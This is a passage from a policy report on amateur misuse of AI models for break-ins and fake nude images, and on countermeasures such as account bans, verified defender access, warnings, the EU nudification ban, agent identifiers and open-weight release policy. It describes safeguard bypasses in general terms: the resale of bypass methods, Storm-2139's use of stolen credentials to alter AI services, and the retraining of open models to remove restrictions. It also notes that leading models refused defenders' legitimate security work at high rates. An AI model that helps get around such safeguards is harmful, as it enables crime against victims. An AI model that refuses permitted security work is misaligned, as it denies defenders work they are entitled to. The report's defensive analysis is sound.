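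Safeguards also lose much of their effect once someone sells a way around them. If a working method takes ten hours to find, a person who wants a single picture will probably give up, but a seller with 1,000 customers spends 36 seconds per customer. Safeguards may therefore push amateurs towards paid services, much as spam filters pushed advertisers towards rented botnets.

### Account bans and stolen keys

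Providers also look for misuse among their customers. According to *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google uses classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), builds protections into the model and disables malicious accounts. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that offenders register new accounts automatically, exploit free trials and keep replacing their accounts. The merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts recovered from a mass suspension within two weeks.

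The cost of a ban depends on how hard it is to replace the account. If the person behind the three-week Cairn campaign had needed a new $20 account every two days, he would have bought 11 accounts for $220, about 4 percent of the estimated $5,000 he spent on models. That expense might stop a teenager with no budget, but it would not stop someone making money from break-ins. Identity checks could raise the cost much further. Phone checks made fake Facebook accounts several times as expensive, and a government ID is harder to get than a SIM card.

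Offenders who can't or won't open an account can use someone else's. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in chatbot accounts and in help with evading bans. In 2026 they saw a notable increase in scams, mostly fake offers of access to Claude. Buyers of stolen access therefore risk being cheated by sellers, as buyers of stolen cards do, and a provider may close a working account the next day.

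The best-documented action against this trade is a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which collected customers' exposed login credentials from public sources. The group used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions. The buyers mainly made sexual images, often of celebrities.

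The division of labour resembled that of the older services. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted them and sold them at several price levels, and "users" made the images. In an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, someone claimed that one access point had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was trying to shift blame to other members, so the number is doubtful.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website central to the business. After the court unsealed the documents in January, members speculated about who the defendants were, accused one another, and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer cases to the police.

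Microsoft considers the action an effective disruption and a strong deterrent. The quarrels suggest that members no longer trusted one another, which British police had tried to achieve among booter users. But Microsoft gives no count of images or customers before and after the seizure. Many seized booters reopened within a day, so an angry reaction in a chat channel is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Another group could collect exposed credentials in the same way.

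Credentials that expire quickly would limit the damage from theft. Anthropic already requires them in its program for security professionals, where keys (long passwords that let software use a model) last at most seven days. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's ordinary customers, though, and a stolen seven-day key would still be useful to an attacker whose agent needs only a day per break-in.

### Verified access for security work

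A provider that refuses every request that could help an attacker also refuses many of the people who test systems for weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI now let defenders who prove who they are and what they do use a model that refuses less. Verified access also lets a provider be stricter with everyone else.

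The table shows both programs, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Level of access | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools |
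| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws and security testing, with specially trained models |

OpenAI tested the levels with requests for advanced attack work. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them. Daybreak Blue removes the separate system that screens requests, but the model still completed only 2.0 percent because it had been trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent. The test does not show how the models would respond to someone who keeps trying to get around a refusal, as the attackers in the published cases did.

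Both companies check identities. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a similar ID check for OpenAI's program. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of that program have also had to log in with a physical security key or return to standard access. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins at its Defense level and stop accepting even the seven-day keys there. These rules matter because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

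The checks probably keep out most amateurs, who would have to show their real name or steal an approved account. They also shut out some legitimate researchers. Anthropic doesn't let individuals apply for its two higher levels, so someone who works alone testing companies' defences can't use the program for that work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but Red Team decisions currently take longer. Approved users may still run into refusals.

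Where an applicant works can also matter. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A private company, partly with one government, is therefore deciding which security researchers worldwide may use its strongest tools.

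The checks also reduce privacy. Members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. The data may include details of flaws that nobody has repaired yet, which a thief could use to break into systems. Requiring identification from everyone who uses a chatbot would be much more intrusive, since people also ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their governments. Both companies require checks only for work that could do serious damage. This avoids most of the loss of privacy, but anonymous customers can still use whatever attack skills the ordinary models provide.

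### Warnings at the moment of a request

The British search adverts reached people who were looking for a booter. An AI provider could target warnings more precisely by showing them to people who ask for help with an attack. Besides refusing, the provider could explain that the request describes a crime, what the usual penalty is, and where to practise legally.

A warning is most likely to work on people who don't realise that what they are doing is serious, such as a teenager who wants to get into a classmate's account. BabidiGhost would learn nothing new from one. Providers could also test warnings much better than the police could test their adverts, by showing a warning to a random half of the customers whose requests they refuse and comparing how many in each half try again. The Dutch and Scandinavian campaigns had mixed results, so providers should run this test before anyone relies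 on warnings.

Diversion goes further by giving young offenders something legal to do with their interest. Britain's Cyber Choices programme and Hack_Right in the Netherlands try to steer young people away from computer crime. This suits the booter market, where most of the operators who gave their age were under 25. It may also suit some users of agents. The OALABS attacker asked Claude to improve his résumé, so he may have been open to a lawful job.

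But a diversion programme has to know whom to contact, so a provider would have to identify the customer and decide when to involve the police, possibly in a country with no such programme. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to watch users. Many people would object to that, and some would move to models that nobody monitors. Automatic warnings, with no report to anyone, avoid most of these problems.

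### Nudification services and the EU ban

Many amateurs reach a model only through a wrapper service, which puts its own name and payment page on a model that someone else built. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and others of 212 services that sold models with their safeguards bypassed. All 212 relied on just eight underlying services. Booter resellers also depended on a few suppliers. Where a company runs the underlying model, it could put many wrapper services out of business at once by closing a few accounts, though they may be able to switch to another model.

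Payments are the other chokepoint. Customers of nudification services are probably more like booter customers than professional criminals, and many might not bother to learn to use cryptocurrency. Complaints to banks could therefore hurt these services as they hurt the spam shops. A woman whose picture appears on such a service has good reason to complain, but she may not know that the service exists or which bank it uses. Someone would have to make test purchases on victims' behalf to identify the bank.

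European law now makes such complaints easier to justify. The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

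The ban covers both purpose-built nudification apps and other systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which describes the provisional agreement of May. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection and safe prompt design as examples of such measures. The second part of the ban could do the most good, because a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can spread fake nudes much faster than a specialised website, as Grok did, and its owner has assets that a regulator can reach.

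Small anonymous services are harder to fine. An operator outside the EU can ignore the penalty and change the site's web address, as booter operators did. The AI Act also generally exempts purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would probably face national criminal law instead. Regulators will therefore need help from payment companies, app stores and search engines. If the ban works, fake nudes should become more expensive on the forums and harder to find through an ordinary search.

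A related rule requires older generative AI systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. In principle, a social network could use these marks to find fake nudes before they spread. Hughes and colleagues found that people on the forums were already requesting and selling watermark removal for AI images, so the marks will mostly help against people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them.

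### Identifiers for agents

When an agent visits a website, the site's owner often can't tell that it is an agent or who is responsible for it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and keeping records of what they do. An identifier would show that the visitor is an agent, and might also show which system it runs on and which company deployed it. If the agent misbehaved, the owner could block it and report it to that company.

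The closest precedent for using agent identifiers is the blacklists of internet addresses that mail providers used against spam. An agent's identifier could be more useful than an internet address because it would stay the same when the agent moved to another server.

But a criminal has no reason to use an honest identifier, so the scheme would constrain him only if websites restricted unidentified visitors. Such restrictions would also burden people who value their anonymity and developers of small, independent agents. Chan and colleagues discuss the risks to privacy and the power that such measures could give a few companies. They also note that the measures are much harder to apply when users run agents themselves.

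Identifiers would help most where an agent needs the site's cooperation, for example to open an account, send messages or buy something. A social network could refuse new accounts to unidentified agents, which would make bot farms more expensive. Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Hughes and colleagues found much more discussion of phone farms in 2026, because operators were using real phones to get around platforms' device checks. The checks didn't stop the operators, but forced them to buy hardware. An agent that breaks in through an old flaw doesn't need the site's cooperation, so identifiers would have done little against BabidiGhost.

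### Repairing software before amateurs reach it

Fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who would exploit it, whatever model they use. Some providers therefore give defenders early access to strong models so that they can find flaws first. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which the company began in April 2026 to use its then newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defence. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

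The models do find serious flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. In the core of a popular operating system, OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain extra control. It was still working with partners to disclose and repair these in August, so disclosing and repairing flaws may now take longer than finding them. Google's CodeMender tool, which repairs flaws automatically, could help with the backlog.

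OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time before advanced attack abilities become widely available. In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI expected these abilities to spread beyond a few actors. If open-weight models catch up in about a year, defenders have that long to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

Installation is the weak point, as BabidiGhost's victims showed. A town hall or small shop that ignores updates today will probably ignore Project Glasswing's too. Much of the protection would have to come from companies that can act for many organizations like these at once. A hosting company can update all its customers' websites, and a software maker can turn on automatic updates and require a second proof of identity at login, which stopped BabidiGhost's agent.

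### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once someone runs a copy on their own computer, the provider can't close their account, read a log of their requests, check their identity or let their keys expire, and they can remove any warnings. A method of getting around the model's safeguards keeps working, because the provider can't change the copy. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum users turned to such models when the commercial ones became harder to misuse. People who trade in child abuse images have retrained open image models, partly to get past built-in restrictions.

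Forum users complained that models run on their own machines were slower and much less capable than commercial ones, and needed expensive hardware. Many offenders therefore rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its servers. That company can close their accounts, but it has many competitors, and losing one provider did not stop BabidiGhost. This makes hosting companies a weaker chokepoint than the few developers of the leading closed models.

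The strongest argument for restricting open-weight models is that a release can't be undone. If a closed model turns out to be good at robbing payment companies, its provider can change it within days, but the provider of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded. If open-weight models stay about a year behind the leading models, safeguards on commercial models will delay amateurs by only about a year.

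Restrictions would also take useful tools away from people who have good reasons not to send their data to an AI company. Hughes and colleagues sorted their forum posts with an open-weight model from OpenAI to keep the sensitive data on their own server. Hospitals, journalists and security researchers can have similar reasons. Hughes and colleagues also warn that alarm about AI can lead to rules that only large, established companies can meet. And an American ban would not stop developers in other countries, such as DeepSeek in China, from releasing models.

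Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open model should be judged by how much risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Most models may add very little, since beginners on the forums did better with ready-made scripts. The first open-weight model that could break into ordinary websites without expert help would add more, because it would give amateurs an ability that providers could until then monitor and withdraw.

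That is a reason to test models before release and delay the few that add a lot of risk, rather than ban open weights. A developer who found that a model could do such break-ins might give defenders access to it several months before releasing it. Legitimate users would have to wait, but they would still get the model. The delay would work only if the main developers in both the United States and China took part and website owners used the time to install the fixes.
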